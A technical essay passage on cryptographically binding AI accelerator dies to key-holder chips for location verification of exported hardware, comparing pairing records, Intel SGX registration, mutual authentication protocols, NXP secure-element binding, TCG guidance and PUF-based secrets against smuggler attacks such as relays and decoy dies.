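The public key starts to matter when the verifier sends a fresh random number *N* and requires D1 to sign it. The verifier then accepts only if all three of these hold:

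Valid(*R*)

Verify(*pk*<sub>K1</sub>, *N*, *s*<sub>K</sub>)

Verify(*pk*<sub>D1</sub>, *N*, *s*<sub>D</sub>)

Here *pk*<sub>K1</sub> and *pk*<sub>D1</sub> are the two public keys in the record, and *s*<sub>K</sub> and *s*<sub>D</sub> are the signatures returned. K1 alone now fails because it cannot produce *s*<sub>D</sub>. The genuine decoy, D2, also fails because its key is not in the record, even though it has a valid certificate and can sign *N*.

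The relay, the false repair and the copied secret still work.

Live proof without a record of the pairing leaves a different gap. In a design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, a server or its BMC identifies the devices present, collects measurements from each one, and checks its certificate chain and its signature over the measurements. D2 could pass all of these checks because none of them compares it with a record of the pairing.

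### NIST's trial with laptops and servers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested records of this kind with several manufacturers. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), published as NIST Special Publication 1800-34, describes the prototype. The manufacturer stores a signed description in each device and ties it to a hardware root of trust. The buyer checks who issued the description, then compares it with the device's actual attributes before handing the device to a user. The buyer can repeat the comparison while the device is in use.

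The project began with laptops, then moved to servers. Dell supplied a PowerEdge R650 server and its Secured Component Verification tool. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied a ProLiant DL360 Gen 10 and its Platform Certificate Verification Tool. The NSA contributed HIRS (Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up). The HIRS acceptance test is a reference implementation for checking a machine's hardware and firmware from construction to retirement.

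In the server phase, the team added a system that gathers security events from many machines. Diamond and colleagues report that this improved their ability to detect unauthorised component swaps and firmware changes. They also warn that some of the tools were still proofs of concept and that adopters would find gaps.

This is encouraging evidence for a buyer who wants to know whether somebody tampered with a server on its way from the factory, because that buyer runs the checking tool and wants a true answer. In an export case, the buyer may be the one who removed D1, and would be running the tool on a machine they control. Comparing reported part numbers is much weaker against such a buyer than against a thief in a warehouse.

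Seagate's contribution came closer to what a compute die would have to do. The company supplied hard drives with interfaces for device authentication and firmware attestation, so the drives could presumably prove their identity instead of just reporting it.

The Trusted Computing Group has since standardised the certificates and reference measurements that suppliers should deliver for checks like NIST's, with requirements that cover servers and components as well as PCs. These requirements do not define the checking tool, so whoever writes it decides whether it challenges the die or only compares strings.

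### How Intel registers a multi-socket server

Intel has a working system in which separate processors prove that they belong to one machine. It supports Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature that runs programs in protected areas of memory called enclaves. An enclave gets its keys from secrets in the processor. In a server with two or more processors, the operating system moves programs between them, so a program would get different keys after each move.

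Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain that all the processors need a common set of keys, but no processor may reveal its own hardware key to get it. The processors therefore create new, shared platform keys. Intel's technical documentation agrees with their account and fills in the steps:

1. At the first start-up, the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) finds no stored platform keys that match the installed processors. Microcode, the low-level code inside each processor, checks that every processor supports SGX and has the same view of the protected memory.
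2. The processors set up protected sessions with one another, sending the messages through ordinary, unprotected memory. The protocol uses each processor's registration key, a 3,072-bit RSA key pair that microcode derives from the processor's hardware key.
3. The microcode generates random 128-bit platform keys and shares them among the processors.
4. Each processor encrypts its own copy of the platform keys with its own hardware key. The BIOS stores these encrypted copies, which Intel calls key blobs, in flash memory.
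5. The microcode produces a platform manifest. It contains information about all the processors, a signature made with each one's registration key, and the platform keys in a form that only the registration service can decrypt.
6. Software on the server, or a proxy if the server has no internet access, sends the manifest to the registration service. The service looks up every processor in a database of the certificates Intel has issued. It checks the signatures, looks for revoked processors, and confirms that the processors are compatible and in a valid arrangement.

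If everything passes, the service can issue the certificates that the server needs for remote attestation. If not, SGX still works inside the machine, but the server cannot attest to anyone outside it. (One entry in Intel's terminology table has the platform keys encrypted with the service's signing key, which looks like a slip, since the rest of the page names a separate encryption key.)

The manifest is much harder to forge than a list of serial numbers because every processor signs it, so adding a processor requires access to that processor's private key. A similar procedure could produce *R* for K1 and D1, with both chips signing before the assembler does.

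Johnson and colleagues gave each processor a separate encrypted copy of the shared platform keys so that the others could carry on if one failed. Intel's documentation accordingly treats the removal of a processor as a normal start-up, with no effect on the remaining processors or the platform keys. If K1 and D1 shared a key in this way, K1 could keep answering after D1 was gone. A binding has to prove that D1 took part, but a signature with a shared key proves only that at least one member of the group did.

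Adding a processor later takes more work. The BIOS detects that the new processor has no matching key blob, disables SGX and creates a request that identifies the processor. The registration service checks that Intel has certified the processor and not revoked it, and that the processor is consistent with the existing machine. The service then returns a membership certificate containing the new processor's public key. After a restart, the microcode verifies this certificate and requires a signature from the new processor before sharing the platform keys with it and creating its key blob.

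The BIOS cannot sign the original request because it has no access to the processor's private key. This does little harm, since the new processor must prove that it holds that key before it receives anything. The same order would suit K1 and D1. An authority would first approve a particular public key, and the existing chip would then require the part claiming that key to prove live that it holds the matching private key.

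Johnson and colleagues also require that a processor moved to another machine stop using the old machine's keys. The key blobs are stored in the old server's flash memory, so a processor moved without that memory has no key blob. The new server then either treats it as a new processor or starts over with new platform keys for every processor.

But the owner can do a factory reset at any time, which deletes the key blobs, and the next start-up creates a new group with a new manifest. The checks Intel describes establish that the processors are genuine and compatible, but not that anybody authorised this particular combination. That is reasonable for SGX, which is meant to protect programs and data. If a location system used the same rule, a smuggler could register K1 with D2 and get a valid new record without deceiving anyone about either part.

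### Certificate or registry

An assembler can store *R* on the board as a certificate or enter it in a central registry that verifiers consult. Windows Server offers a similar choice for TPMs on a smaller scale. It can check the TPM's certificate chain or compare a hash of the TPM's public key with a list that an administrator maintains. Intel combines the two approaches. It uses a registration service to accept or reject groups of processors, and a data centre can cache the resulting certificates locally so that servers need not contact Intel every time they start.

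To forge a certificate, an attacker has to steal the issuer's signing key or persuade the issuer to sign something false. TCG's format lets any entity issue a Platform Certificate, so the verifier also needs a strict list of acceptable issuers. A registry without signed entries is easier to corrupt, because anyone who gains permission to edit it can change a pair. But a registry can reveal that somebody has listed D1 with two different key holders, which a verifier who sees one certificate at a time would probably miss.

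Both kinds of record go out of date. A certificate's signature still verifies after K1 and D1 are separated, so the verifier has to check a revocation list or look for an amendment to learn that the issuer has withdrawn the certificate. A registry needs only one changed entry, which every verifier sees at the next query. But neither record updates automatically when somebody unsolders a chip, so if only the smuggler knows, even a perfectly maintained registry will still list K1 with D1.

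A certificate stored on the board may give a competitor or an attacker a detailed component list that the owner would rather keep private. A permanent public key also makes the board easy to recognise wherever it turns up. A registry can keep these details from strangers, but its operator gets a list of every board and perhaps every owner. That list is much of a registry's appeal to a regulator, but customers may object to a foreign government or a chip supplier holding it.

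Intel's service has access to a machine's platform keys for a time under both direct and indirect registration, which is why Johnson and colleagues restrict each machine to one registration service. With direct registration, the service keeps the encrypted keys in its database. With indirect registration, it uses them only long enough to generate a certificate and then keeps only metadata, but the owner has to preserve the manifest. A registry for K1 and D1 would need only their public keys, so its operator could not use its records to impersonate them.

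A verifier that relies on a certificate has to trust that the issuer was honest and careful when it signed. If the verifier uses a registry instead, it also has to trust the operator at the time of each query, and the registry has to be available. I expect a registry of signed records to work best for tracking exported dies.

A regulator needs a list of the exported dies anyway. If the assembler signed each entry, the operator could not invent pairs without being detected.

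### Factory steps and running costs

To make a record based on serial numbers, the assembler scans or reads both and saves them. A record based on public keys requires a test station to read K1's certificate, send D1 a random number, check D1's signature, and pass both public keys to a signing service. The signature check catches a misread key and prevents the kind of false registration that weakened the station-to-station protocol.

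The extra work at assembly should not take long. If it occupied a test station for 10 seconds per board, a million boards would need about 2,800 hours of station time. At 10 kilobytes per board, the records would fill 10 gigabytes. These figures are illustrative, but they would have to be far too low for time or storage to become a serious obstacle.

NSA already has a tool that takes a list of components and produces a Platform Certificate in any of three generations of the format. NSA's *Tutorial* on writing a hardware manifest by hand notes that the list can come from a manufacturing system or inventory data, or that someone can edit it manually. This makes the tool easy to fit into a factory, but the issuer can sign a mistaken or dishonest list as easily as a correct one. The assembler therefore has to control who can submit lists, as well as who can use the signing key.

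Keeping the records usable probably costs more than creating them. Somebody has to protect the signing key, publish revocations and answer queries for as long as the boards remain in service, which may be longer than the assembler stays in business. Firmware updates can add to the work. Intel issues a new registration certificate for every processor in its multi-socket scheme whenever it releases microcode with a new security version, generally no more than twice a year. At that rate, a million processors would need up to ten million certificates over five years.

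An assembler can avoid most of this by recording a key that firmware updates do not change, such as the identity key that NVIDIA burns into the H100. A DICE key that depends on the first layer of firmware would need a new record whenever that layer changed. If the die has no usable key, the assembler can record only its serial number. Adding a key would require changing the die's design or finding something in the existing silicon that can serve as a secret.

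## Mutual authentication with a secret in the die

A pairing record helps only if the verifier asks D1 to sign every challenge. A designer can move that check into the key holder, K1. K1 and D1 share a secret pairing key, and K1 signs nothing until D1 proves it has the key.

D1 sends a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. It does not send the pairing key itself, because anyone with a probe on the board's wires could record it. Only a holder of the key can compute or check the tag, and nobody can work out the key from the tag.

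### A protocol with a shared key

Let *k* be the pairing key and *N* the verifier's random number. K1 and D1 each supply a random number, *n*<sub>K</sub> and *n*<sub>D</sub>. Inside the brackets, "K1" and "D1" stand for the chips' identities.

1. Verifier → K1: *N*
2. K1 → D1: *N*, *n*<sub>K</sub>
3. D1 → K1: *n*<sub>D</sub>, MAC(*k*; "die", D1, K1, *N*, *n*<sub>K</sub>, *n*<sub>D</sub>)
4. K1 → D1: MAC(*k*; "key holder", K1, D1, *N*, *n*<sub>K</sub>, *n*<sub>D</sub>)
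5. K1 → verifier: Sign(K1's private key; *N*, D1)

K1 checks D1's tag after step 3 and stops if the tag is wrong.

K1 cannot tell whether *N* is new, because *N* arrives over a network the smuggler controls. K1 therefore uses *n*<sub>K</sub> to confirm that D1's tag is not a recording, and D1 uses *n*<sub>D</sub> to confirm the same about K1's tag. The words "die" and "key holder" stop an attacker from returning a chip's own tag to it as if the other chip had made it. The identities prevent misbinding, in which one partner accepts a tag made for another.

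A location check does not need step 4, in which K1 authenticates itself to D1. That step becomes useful if D1 is designed not to compute without K1, because a smuggler would then have to take K1 to site B as well, or relay its messages there. But a fault in K1, a cheap part, would then disable a very expensive processor.

### Why the verifier's challenge must reach the die

Suppose K1 authenticates D1 once, when the server starts, and then signs every challenge until the next restart. If D1 passes at 9:00 and someone removes it from the board at 10:00 while K1 stays powered, K1 still signs a challenge at noon. The authentication and the signature are both genuine, but D1 contributed nothing to the signature. In the notation of the binding condition, used(K1, *N*) is true and used(D1, *N*) is false.

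Sending *N* to D1 in step 2 closes this gap, because a tag that D1 computed at 9:00 cannot cover a random number that the verifier chose at noon.

K1 could get much the same assurance by choosing a new *n*<sub>K</sub> after each *N* arrives and not passing *N* on. That assurance would then depend on K1's firmware always following that order and never reusing an earlier result to save time. If the tag covers *N* instead, a reused result fails the check. The verifier still has to trust that K1 checked the tag, because it does not hold *k* and cannot check the tag itself.

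Involving D1 also slows each timed answer. Steps 2 to 4 transfer roughly 100 bytes. Many secure elements communicate over I2C, a two-wire bus that uses nine bits to send each byte. At 400 kilobits per second, the transfer would take 2.25 milliseconds, which would add almost 340 kilometres to the distance bound, not counting computation time on either chip. K1 can save some of this time by answering the verifier before it performs step 4.

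### The same check with public keys

With a shared key, anyone who extracts *k* from K1 can imitate D1. Public-key cryptography removes that risk, because D1's private key stays in D1 and K1 needs only the public key. SPDM, the protocol that server components use to query one another, can carry the exchange. From version 1.2 it can set up an encrypted session in which both sides authenticate, as the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) explains. In that guidance the processor is the requester and the TPM responds. Once the chips have each other's certificates, a simplified exchange between D1 and K1 looks like this:

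1. D1 → K1: *r*<sub>D</sub>, *g*<sup>*x*</sup>
2. K1 → D1: *r*<sub>K</sub>, *g*<sup>*y*</sup>, Sign(K1's private key; transcript)
3. D1 → K1: Sign(D1's private key; transcript), MAC(session key; transcript)
4. K1 → D1: MAC(session key; transcript)
5. K1 → D1, encrypted: *N*
6. D1 → K1, encrypted: Sign(D1's private key; *N*, K1)

The transcript is a record of the exchange so far, including the certificates. The random numbers *r*<sub>D</sub> and *r*<sub>K</sub> make every transcript new, so a signature from an earlier exchange fails verification. Both sides derive the session key from *g*<sup>*x*</sup> and *g*<sup>*y*</sup> by the Diffie-Hellman method. The signatures reveal any change to a message or certificate in transit. The MACs show that each signer also holds the session key. Krawczyk built this check into SIGMA to protect against misbinding.

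Steps 5 and 6 adapt the session to a location check. They are needed because any software with the session's secrets can reply within the session without using D1's private key, and the Trusted Computing Group lets start-up firmware pass those secrets to later software to avoid a new handshake. A signature over *N* requires the private key, and K1 can forward the signature to a verifier that needs to check D1 directly.

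K1 must also compare D1's certificate with one stored identity, or D2 passes.

### NXP's secure element

The Dutch chip maker NXP sells the EdgeLock SE05x family of secure elements for connected devices such as industrial sensors. Its *EdgeLock SE05x Quick start guide with Raspberry Pi* (2022) defines binding as a pairing after which only the paired processor can use the secure element's services, and vice versa. Binding is meant to stop attacks such as replacing either chip or intercepting the traffic between them.

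The binding uses SCP03, a standard secure-channel protocol. The manufacturer writes the same three 128-bit keys into the processor and the secure element. For each session, the chips derive a new encryption key from the first and new MAC keys from the second. The third encrypts replacement keys.

In NXP's *Binding a host device to EdgeLock SE05x* (2020), the company says that manufacturers can bind the chips at different stages of production and choose among "incremental security levels", depending on what the device needs and what its processor can protect. The company's documents together suggest the following ranking, from weakest to strongest:

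| Configuration | What D2 needs to take D1's place |
|---|---|
| No secure channel | Nothing |
| NXP's default keys | Keys that NXP has published |
| New keys, the same in every unit of a product | Nothing, if D2 comes from the same product |
| Different keys for each pair, in ordinary memory | A copy of D1's memory |
| Different keys for each pair, in protected storage | Keys extracted from D1's protected storage |

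Many products probably belong near the top of this table. An NXP slide presentation calls SCP03 "not mandatory in usual use cases". NXP's *SE050* (2021), a set of user guidelines for one chip in the family, explains that every chip of a given type ships with the same default keys. NXP prints those keys in a public document and includes them in its software. The guidelines therefore require manufacturers to replace the default keys at first use and store the new ones securely in the processor.

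Unique keys are also not enough if the channel is optional, because a decoy could send commands without it. NXP lets the manufacturer make the channel mandatory. This would stop D2 from using K1, but a compromised D1 could still undo the pairing, because D1 normally holds all three keys and the third can be used to install a new set. To make the binding permanent, a manufacturer would presumably keep the third key out of D1, since ordinary sessions do not use it.

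### Patents from STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton

A secure element and its processor are often made in different factories and first brought together at a third site, which may be less secure than either. *Method and apparatus for cryptographically aligning and binding a secure element* (Pilozzi, 2022), a patent assigned to STMicroelectronics, describes how to give both chips a pairing key without exposing it at the third site.

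In the symmetric version, both chip factories use a master key *M*. The secure element's factory computes

*E* = *F*(*M*, identity of K1, batch password)

*C* = Encrypt(*E*; *k*)

and stores both *k* and *C* in K1. The processor's factory hides *M* in D1's software, disguised with D1's own identifier. When the assembler connects the chips, D1 reads *C* and K1's identity, recovers *M*, recomputes *E* and decrypts *C* to get *k*. D1 can then delete *M*. The pairing key never crosses the board unencrypted, and the assembler needs no hardware security module, the specialised machine that chip factories use to protect keys.

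The weak point is that every processor contains *M* until assembly. Anyone who recovered *M* and the batch password from one unassembled processor could compute the pairing key of every K1 in the batch whose *C* they could read. This is a real concern because, according to the patent, the host may have reduced security capabilities or none.

A public-key version avoids the master key. Each chip has its own private key and sends the other its public key, and both compute *k* by the Diffie-Hellman method. Each chip can use certificates to check that the other is authorised to pair. Without them, a new K1 could pair with the first processor it was connected to. The authorisation must also be specific to the particular pair of chips, or D2 could take D1's place at assembly.

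Nuvoton, a Taiwanese maker of TPMs and server controllers, has applied for a patent on a design closer to the one at the start of this section. *Binding of TPM and Root Device* (Alon, Hershman and Morav, 2019) describes a computer in which a small controller checks the main processor's start-up code before letting the processor run. An attacker could replace that controller with one that approves any code, so the factory puts the same secret key in the controller and the TPM. After start-up, the main processor requests a challenge from the TPM, passes it to the controller and returns the controller's MAC to the TPM. If the MAC is correct, the TPM releases a resource the computer needs, such as the key to an encrypted disk or a key for proving the computer's identity.

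The main processor must start this exchange because a TPM only responds to commands. The processor never receives the secret. In an alternative version, the TPM stores only a public key.

The method releases an identity key only after a correct answer, which is how K1 should work. However, it authenticates the controller, which in a server may be the BMC, while the main processor only carries messages. If a smuggler removed D1 and left the TPM and the BMC at site A, those two could still complete the exchange through any processor able to pass messages between them. The method would bind K1 to D1 only if the secret and the circuit that uses it were inside D1.

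### A host secret for an ordinary TPM

According to NXP's *EdgeLock SE05x to implement TPM-like functionality* (2021), TPMs typically lack secure binding to a host. NXP was promoting a rival product, but the Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) suggests the claim was accurate, because it builds a binding out of existing TPM commands. Its contributors include engineers from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA.

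One attack it addresses is a transplant. A TPM can hold a secret, such as a disk key, and release it only if its registers show that the machine started normally. The measurements that fill those registers are not confidential, so an attacker can learn them, move the TPM to another machine, repeat them there and obtain the secret.

The remedy relies on a Host Secret, a value unique to each machine that only trusted software can read. It may be in the CPU or in other storage that only the host's firmware can reach. The method has four steps:

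1. During setup, trusted software checks the TPM's certificate chain and opens an encrypted session with it. It creates a storage location that software can extend but not overwrite, and that the TPM clears whenever it restarts.
2. The software attaches a rule to the protected secret. The TPM may release the secret only if that location contains *H* = Hash(starting value, *s*), where *s* is a value derived from the Host Secret.
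3. At every start-up, early firmware sends *s* to the TPM in encrypted form, and the TPM extends the location with it.
4. Any later software can then ask the TPM to release the protected secret.

Anyone may read *H*. A thief who knows *H* still cannot set the location to it, because the TPM accepts only values to extend the location with, and it is infeasible to work out *s* from *H*.

If K1 is a TPM, a manufacturer could attach a similar rule to K1's signing key. A transplanted K1 would then restart without *s* and be unable to sign. But this arrangement fails the noon challenge because D1 would take part only at start-up. A verifier would learn that D1 was connected when K1 last started, and a smuggler using a relay would need D1 online only during start-up. To meet the binding condition, K1 would also need a fresh contribution from D1 for every *N*.

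### Who chooses the secret, and when

If the assembler generates *k*, it can write *k* into both chips and keep no copy. Anyone who sees *k* during this process can build a working decoy, so the production line needs protection that ordinary assembly does not. NXP will write customers' keys into its chips for orders of more than 150,000 units. Its distributors and partners do so for orders of any size, and a manufacturer with suitable key-management equipment can write the keys itself.

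The die's copy of the secret usually goes into fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that the maker can program only once. STMicroelectronics has a system that lets customers install their secrets in its processors' fuses at a contract manufacturer they do not trust. The system also counts the installations, which should reveal any units made without permission.

The best time to program the fuses is not obvious. A die maker can do it while testing the die, in its own secure facility, but does not yet know which key holder the die will meet. It could send the assembler a list of die secrets, though that list would be a very attractive thing to steal. D1 could instead derive the pairing key as

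*k* = *F*(die secret, identity of K1)

and release it once, during assembly, encrypted with K1's public key. The assembler would then permanently disable the release function. If the maker leaves the fuses blank until assembly, it avoids the list, but any die that leaves the line unprogrammed can later receive whatever secret its owner chooses.

With public keys, each chip generates its own private key, and the assembler only has to carry the public keys between them. The assembler no longer has to keep anything confidential, but it still has to make sure nobody substitutes a different key.

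Whichever method the makers choose, they should not use one pairing key for a whole product line. If a million boards share *k*, extracting it once exposes every pairing. The smuggler in the running case would not need to extract it, since a genuine D2 would already hold the right key. NXP recommends that symmetric secrets differ in every chip when the use case allows, and the Trusted Computing Group assumes a different Host Secret in every machine.

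### What happens if the firmware is replaced

The 2023 guidance assumes that the software with access to the Host Secret behaves correctly. The Trusted Computing Group drops that assumption in its 2026 guidance, a draft for public comment. An attacker who can get between a processor and its TPM can probably also reach the connection through which the processor loads its start-up firmware. If the attacker replaces that firmware, the replacement can read and misuse the secret. The group concludes that a static secret known to early boot software is insufficient against such an attacker.

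This objection is serious for a location check because the smuggler owns the server. Firmware that can read *k* can also reveal it, and a decoy at site A can then use *k* for as long as K1 accepts it. Installing good firmware afterwards does not help, because the secret in the fuses does not change.

Many processors run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which makes the firmware harder to replace. But an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. The Trusted Computing Group also mentions bugs in authentic firmware and assumes that an attacker with physical access can bypass an external root of trust.

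A die can limit the damage from malicious firmware if a hardware circuit computes the MAC and firmware can request tags but never read *k*. The firmware could then make D1 answer on behalf of a distant K1, which amounts to a relay, but could not copy the secret into D2. The makers could also tie the secret to the firmware, so that altered firmware gets a different secret. The 2023 guidance already allows this, since it lists DICE as one way to derive the Host Secret. The 2026 guidance builds on DICE keys whose certificates a remote verifier can check.

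### The running case

Suppose K1 and D1 share a unique pairing key, D1's tag covers *N*, and K1 will not sign without that tag. Using K1 alone fails because no chip at site A can compute the tag. Using D2 as the genuine decoy also fails because D2 holds a different key, and its manufacturer's certificate does not help.

The relay succeeds, because D1 can compute the tag at site B and send it back, although the extra distance lengthens the reply.

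A false repair succeeds if the smuggler can write D2's key into K1. Changing a registry entry would not be enough, because K1 does its own checking. Whoever holds the key that authorises updates can therefore re-pair K1. If that key is in D1's firmware, the smuggler may be able to get it without deceiving anyone at the manufacturer.

The smuggler can also succeed with a copy of *k*, which could come from D1, K1 or a factory's records, whereas in the public-key version only D1 holds its private key. In either version, a copy of K1's own private key can also fool a verifier that sees only K1's signature.

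### Does the die still need a key holder?

If D1 can authenticate itself to K1, it could presumably authenticate itself to the verifier. A die with its own private key could sign *N* directly, making K1 and the pairing unnecessary. Three arguments for keeping K1 need answers.

One is that secure elements resist tampering better than large processors do. NXP's *EdgeLock® SE051* product page, for example, advertises a Common Criteria EAL 6+ certificate and level 4, the highest, for physical security under the US standard FIPS 140-3. But the smuggler does not have to attack the stronger chip. Let *a* be the cost of extracting D1's secret and *b* the cost of extracting the secrets in K1. If D1 signs for itself, a copy costs *a*. If K1 signs after authenticating D1, the smuggler can use either copy, so the cost is

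min(*a*, *b*) ≤ *a*

Adding K1 therefore cannot make a copy more expensive, however large *b* is. The inequality assumes that D1 would protect a signing key as well as it protects the pairing key. If a die computes MACs in a small hardware circuit but would need firmware to make signatures, its pairing key may be safer than a signing key would be, and K1 then adds some security.

Older dies provide a better argument for using a key holder. An older die may be able to compute a MAC with a symmetric secret but have no private key or certificate. The verifier could check its MACs only by holding a copy of the secret, and anyone with that copy could impersonate the die. K1 can check the MAC locally and sign the result, and anyone can verify that signature. This argument is good if such dies exist in useful numbers. The H100 is not one of them, since it already signs with its own key.

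A party other than the chip maker, such as a regulator, may also want to control the signing key so that it doesn't have to depend on the GPU company's certificates or closed firmware. The regulator could put its own key in K1, decide when to revoke it, and set the rules for its use. It would then control who can issue signatures, but it still wouldn't have independent evidence that D1 is present, because the GPU company designed the circuit and firmware that produce D1's tag.

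The Trusted Computing Group's more general reason for keeping a TPM beside a processor with its own root of trust is that the TPM has advanced features the processor may lack. A server owner may well want those features, but they do not help locate the die. For a new AI processor, a signing key in the die is simpler than mutual authentication and at least as secure in most cases. Mutual authentication makes more sense for dies that cannot sign, or where a regulator insists on its own key.

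### What it costs

A 256-bit pairing key needs 256 fuses. NXP's three keys would need 384, or 768 if the maker stored every bit twice to guard against faulty fuses. Even 768 fuses would take up a tiny area on a large processor. A die that already has a secret for DICE or for its own attestation may need no extra fuses, because it can derive the pairing key from that secret.

Firmware will probably cost more. The shared-key protocol needs little beyond a MAC and a random number generator in each chip. With SPDM, both chips also have to handle certificates, signatures and encrypted sessions, and two companies may have to test their implementations together. Someone then has to maintain that code for as long as the boards are in use.

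How much mutual authentication slows booting depends on the type of cryptography. The Trusted Computing Group chose a session based on the Host Secret for each boot because it needs only hashing, while the alternative needs a slower public-key operation. The group's 2026 guidance did not consider boot time. Data-centre servers restart much less often than laptops, so a short delay should be tolerable, and the time added to every location check is a greater concern.

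Factory handling is likely to be the largest expense. The makers need secure equipment to generate and install the keys, and they must test that each finished pair works. A board with a corrupted key cannot prove its identity. Pilozzi suggests storing an encrypted backup in the secure element so that the processor can recover a damaged key, which saves boards but creates another copy to protect.

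None of this spending helps if the die has no place for a secret. Adding fuses to hold one requires changing the chip's design, which doesn't help dies already sold. Those dies would have to derive a secret from variations in their existing silicon.

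## Deriving the die's secret from manufacturing variation

Two processors of the same design always differ slightly, because a factory cannot control every transistor exactly. One transistor may switch on at a slightly lower voltage than its neighbour, or a signal may take slightly longer on one chip than on another. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns these differences into data. A die can compute a secret from that data, so nobody has to write one into it.

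A common kind of PUF uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast on-chip memory that almost every processor contains. An SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input. Each inverter feeds the other, so the pair settles at either 0 or 1. When the power comes on, the cell's first value depends on which transistor starts conducting first. Bijnens and van der Leest (2024) attribute that order to small differences in threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on, in *SRAM PUF*, an article for the chip-design company Synopsys. Those differences are set during manufacturing, so each cell tends to start at the same value, and the pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip.

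Some cells are too evenly balanced to be reliable. *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram* (2024) reports how often individual cells started at 1. Most were clearly biased toward 0 or 1, but a few could start at either value. Two readings of the same chip are therefore similar but rarely identical.

### One key or many challenges

Engineers call a PUF "weak" if it can answer only a limited number of challenges and "strong" if it can answer a practically unlimited number. The terms do not describe how secure the PUF is. In an SRAM PUF, the challenge is a memory address and the response is the start-up value stored there. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026) puts the number of addresses between 2<sup>10</sup> and 2<sup>30</sup>, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A chip normally uses an SRAM PUF to derive one key and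 does not reveal the response.

The standard many-challenge design is the arbiter PUF. A signal races along two paths through *N* stages, and each bit of the challenge decides whether the paths cross at one stage. A circuit at the end outputs one bit showing which path was faster. A 64-stage design has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible challenges. A verifier could record some challenges and responses at the factory, then use each pair once to recognise the chip later.

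The weakness is that a short formula describes all those responses. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write it as

*r* = sign(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*N*</sub>*x*<sub>*N*</sub>)

where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the difference in delay at stage *i*, and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the product of the challenge bits from stage *i* onward, with each bit written as +1 or −1. A 64-stage PUF has only 64 unknown delays, so a machine-learning program can estimate them from a modest number of recorded pairs and predict the rest.

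Designers responded with more complicated circuits, but these have not stayed secure for long. Fei and colleagues note that researchers broke the Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, by 2020, and the Heterogeneous Feed-Forward PUF, proposed in 2020, by 2024. Some designs passed standard randomness tests shortly before someone modelled them. Fei and colleagues therefore propose calculating a bound on what any attacker could predict, without training a particular model. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting an attack's accuracy together with the number of challenge-response pairs the attacker needed, since attacks on two PUFs can reach the same accuracy with very different numbers of pairs.

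D1 does not need a many-challenge PUF, because a single key lets it answer any number of challenges with the message authentication codes described earlier. Imam and colleagues give SRAM a much larger set of logical inputs by hashing a device-specific sequence of addresses. They designed this method for small devices that lack the resources for public-key cryptography, a constraint that hardly applies to an AI processor.

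### From a noisy reading to a stable key

A key with one wrong bit is useless, so the die has to correct its reading before using it. The usual method is a fuzzy extractor, which combines an error-correcting code with a hash. At enrolment, the die takes a first reading *R*, chooses a random key *k* and computes helper data

*h* = *R* ⊕ Encode(*k*)

where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 wherever two bits differ, and Encode adds redundancy. The die stores *h* and erases *R* and *k*. After a later restart it takes a new reading *R*′ and computes

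*k* = Decode(*R*′ ⊕ *h*)

This works because *R*′ ⊕ *h* equals Encode(*k*) with errors exactly where cells have changed since enrolment. The simplest code repeats each key bit five times and decodes by majority vote:

| Value | Bits |
|---|---|
| Key bit *k* | 1 |
| Encode(*k*) | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| First reading *R* | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Helper data *h* | 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Later reading *R*′, with the third cell changed | 0 1 0 0 1 |
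| *R*′ ⊕ *h* | 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Majority | 1 |

Suppose each cell has a 10% chance of differing from its first reading. The majority is wrong if at least three of the five cells change, which has probability

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086

A 128-bit key needs every bit to be right. At a failure rate of 0.86% per bit, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.0086)<sup>128</sup>, or about 67%. D1 would fail to recover its key in about two boots out of three, and each failure would look to a verifier like a missing die.

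Helper data normally sits in ordinary memory, which anyone may read. *PUF-Based Authentication* (2018), a University of New Mexico lecture, says that helper data must therefore reveal as little as possible about the reading. In the example, an attacker who sees 1 0 0 1 0 knows that the first reading was either that pattern or its opposite, 0 1 1 0 1. If cells start at 0 and 1 equally often, the attacker learns nothing about *k*. But if 60% of cells start at 1, the second pattern is more likely because it has three 1s, and the attacker can guess that *k* is 1 with 60% confidence. Designers compensate by starting with more secret material than they need and hashing it down to a shorter key.

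### A stronger code

*Hardware device binding and mutual authentication* (2014), a patent from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes a more realistic design. At enrolment, the circuit reads 2,474 bits from the PUF. It encodes the first 179 into a 255-bit codeword using a BCH code, which adds check bits so that a decoder can find and correct scattered errors. It repeats each bit of the codeword nine times, giving 2,295 bits, and XORs these with the remaining 2,295 PUF bits to make the helper data. It then hashes those same PUF bits into a 128-bit seed.

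The repetition code removes most errors, and the BCH code corrects the few that remain, up to 10 in a codeword with these dimensions. If errors are independent, the chance of losing the key is approximately:

| Code | PUF bits | Failure at 10% noise | Failure at 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold repetition | 640 | 67% | 97% |
| BCH with nine-fold repetition | 2,474 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

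Using four times as many cells reduces the failure rate from two boots in three to about one in 700 trillion. The last column shows how sensitive that figure is to noise. Heat affects many cells at once, so a code chosen for the average reading may fail much more often on a hot chip.

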